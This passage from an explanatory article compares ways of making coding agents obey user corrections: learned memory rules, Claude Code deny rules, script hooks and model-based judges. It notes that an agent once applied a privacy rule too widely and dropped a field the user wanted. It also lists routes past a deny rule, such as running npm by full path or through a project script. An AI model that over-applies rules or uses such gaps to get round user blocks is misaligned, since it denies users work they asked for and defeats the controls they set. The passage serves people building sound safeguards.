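The agent could also apply a rule too widely. One participant in the user study had banned showing personal information to users, and the agent left out a customer identification field the participant wanted to keep. The participant then added a list of what did and didn't count as personal information. Across the study, participants refined 13 rules that had gone wrong in their first task, and agents applied 12 of them correctly in the second.

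Zoro did much worse in the TellOnce tests, where its violation rates were mostly close to those of agents with no memory. In Ma and colleagues' evaluation, Zoro enforced rules that people had written for the project, but in the TellOnce tests it had to learn preferences from a simulated user's complaints and then apply them, with nobody to refine the rules or review the evidence. Zoro may therefore be better suited to users who are willing to maintain a set of rules than to those who want the agent to learn from corrections automatically.

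### Blocking the action

The harness can block a forbidden command. In Claude Code, the user can add the deny rule `Bash(npm *)`, which stops commands that begin with `npm`. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. The block therefore works even if the model has lost the correction or has a strong tendency to use npm. It also blocks `npm` inside longer commands, such as `cd shop && npm install`.

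The rule covers only the forms of the command it matches, so the agent can still run npm by its full file path or run a project script that calls npm. The rule would also block `npm view`, which only looks up information about a package, and Claude Code doesn't let users make exceptions to a deny rule. The user could ban only `npm install`, but then the agent could use the short form, `npm i`.

A hook can be more precise because it runs the user's script before each command. The script can allow `npm view` and block installations. It can also send Claude a reason, such as "This repository uses pnpm", which repeats the correction when the agent is about to make the mistake. Unlike a reminder in a file, this message comes with a block that the agent can't ignore.

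But the script can contain mistakes. Anthropic's sample hook blocks any command that contains a certain phrase. A user who adapts it to search for `npm install` would also block `pnpm install`, because "pnpm" contains the letters "npm", and the agent couldn't follow the correction. The script can also let through a command it should block, because Claude Code runs the command if the script crashes with an ordinary error code.

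Anthropic calls hooks "deterministic" and recommends them for actions that must happen every time. The harness does run the hook every time, but an error in the script can still produce the wrong result. A hook meant to block an action must also run before it. Guadagno's git hooks ran too late to prevent the edits, and a Claude Code hook that runs after a command can't undo it.

Blocks also need upkeep. If the team later switches to npm, an agent might notice that a line in CLAUDE.md is out of date and ask about it, but a hook will keep blocking npm until someone changes it.

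### A rule that no simple script can check

"Do not mock the payment service" is much harder to enforce than the pnpm rule. No single command creates a mock, so there is nothing obvious to block. A script could search for the word "mock", but it would miss a "stub" or an "offline mode" and wrongly flag a permitted mock of the email service.

Repeating the rule or writing it in CLAUDE.md still works as a reminder, and the user can include the reason, as in "Use the payment company's real test service, because the tests must cover declined cards and timeouts."

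A script can check for a sign that the agent followed the rule. For instance, it could fail if no request reaches the payment company's test service while the tests run. This would catch the mock in the checkout session, which replaced the service completely, but it would miss an agent that sent one request to the service and mocked everything else. TellOnce avoids such indirect checks because it requires each check to preserve the full meaning of the user's rule.

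A language model can judge the code instead. Claude Code offers two ways to do this. A prompt hook sends the proposed edit to a model, which returns yes or no. An agent hook, which is still experimental, starts a second agent that can read other files before deciding. That could help when the payment test looks harmless and the mock is in a different file. In both cases, enforcing the rule depends on a model again, although this one makes only one decision.

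Even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms when violations are rare. Zhou and colleagues tested their model-based checker on 48 examples. It caught 23 of 24 violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 acceptable examples. Suppose it checks 50 edits to the payment tests and one of them contains a forbidden mock. The expected numbers of alarms are:

- correct alarms: 1 × 23/24 = 0.96
- false alarms: 49 × 2/24 = 4.08

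About four out of five alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead the agent to rewrite a good test. The sample was small, so the real error rate could be higher or lower.

A Claude Code hook can also leave the decision to the user by asking for approval whenever the agent tries to edit a payment test. The user would recognize a mock whatever it was called. The hook has to cover shell commands too, because an agent can use them to change files. This works best if such edits are rare. Anthropic warns that by about the tenth approval, people click through requests without really reviewing them.
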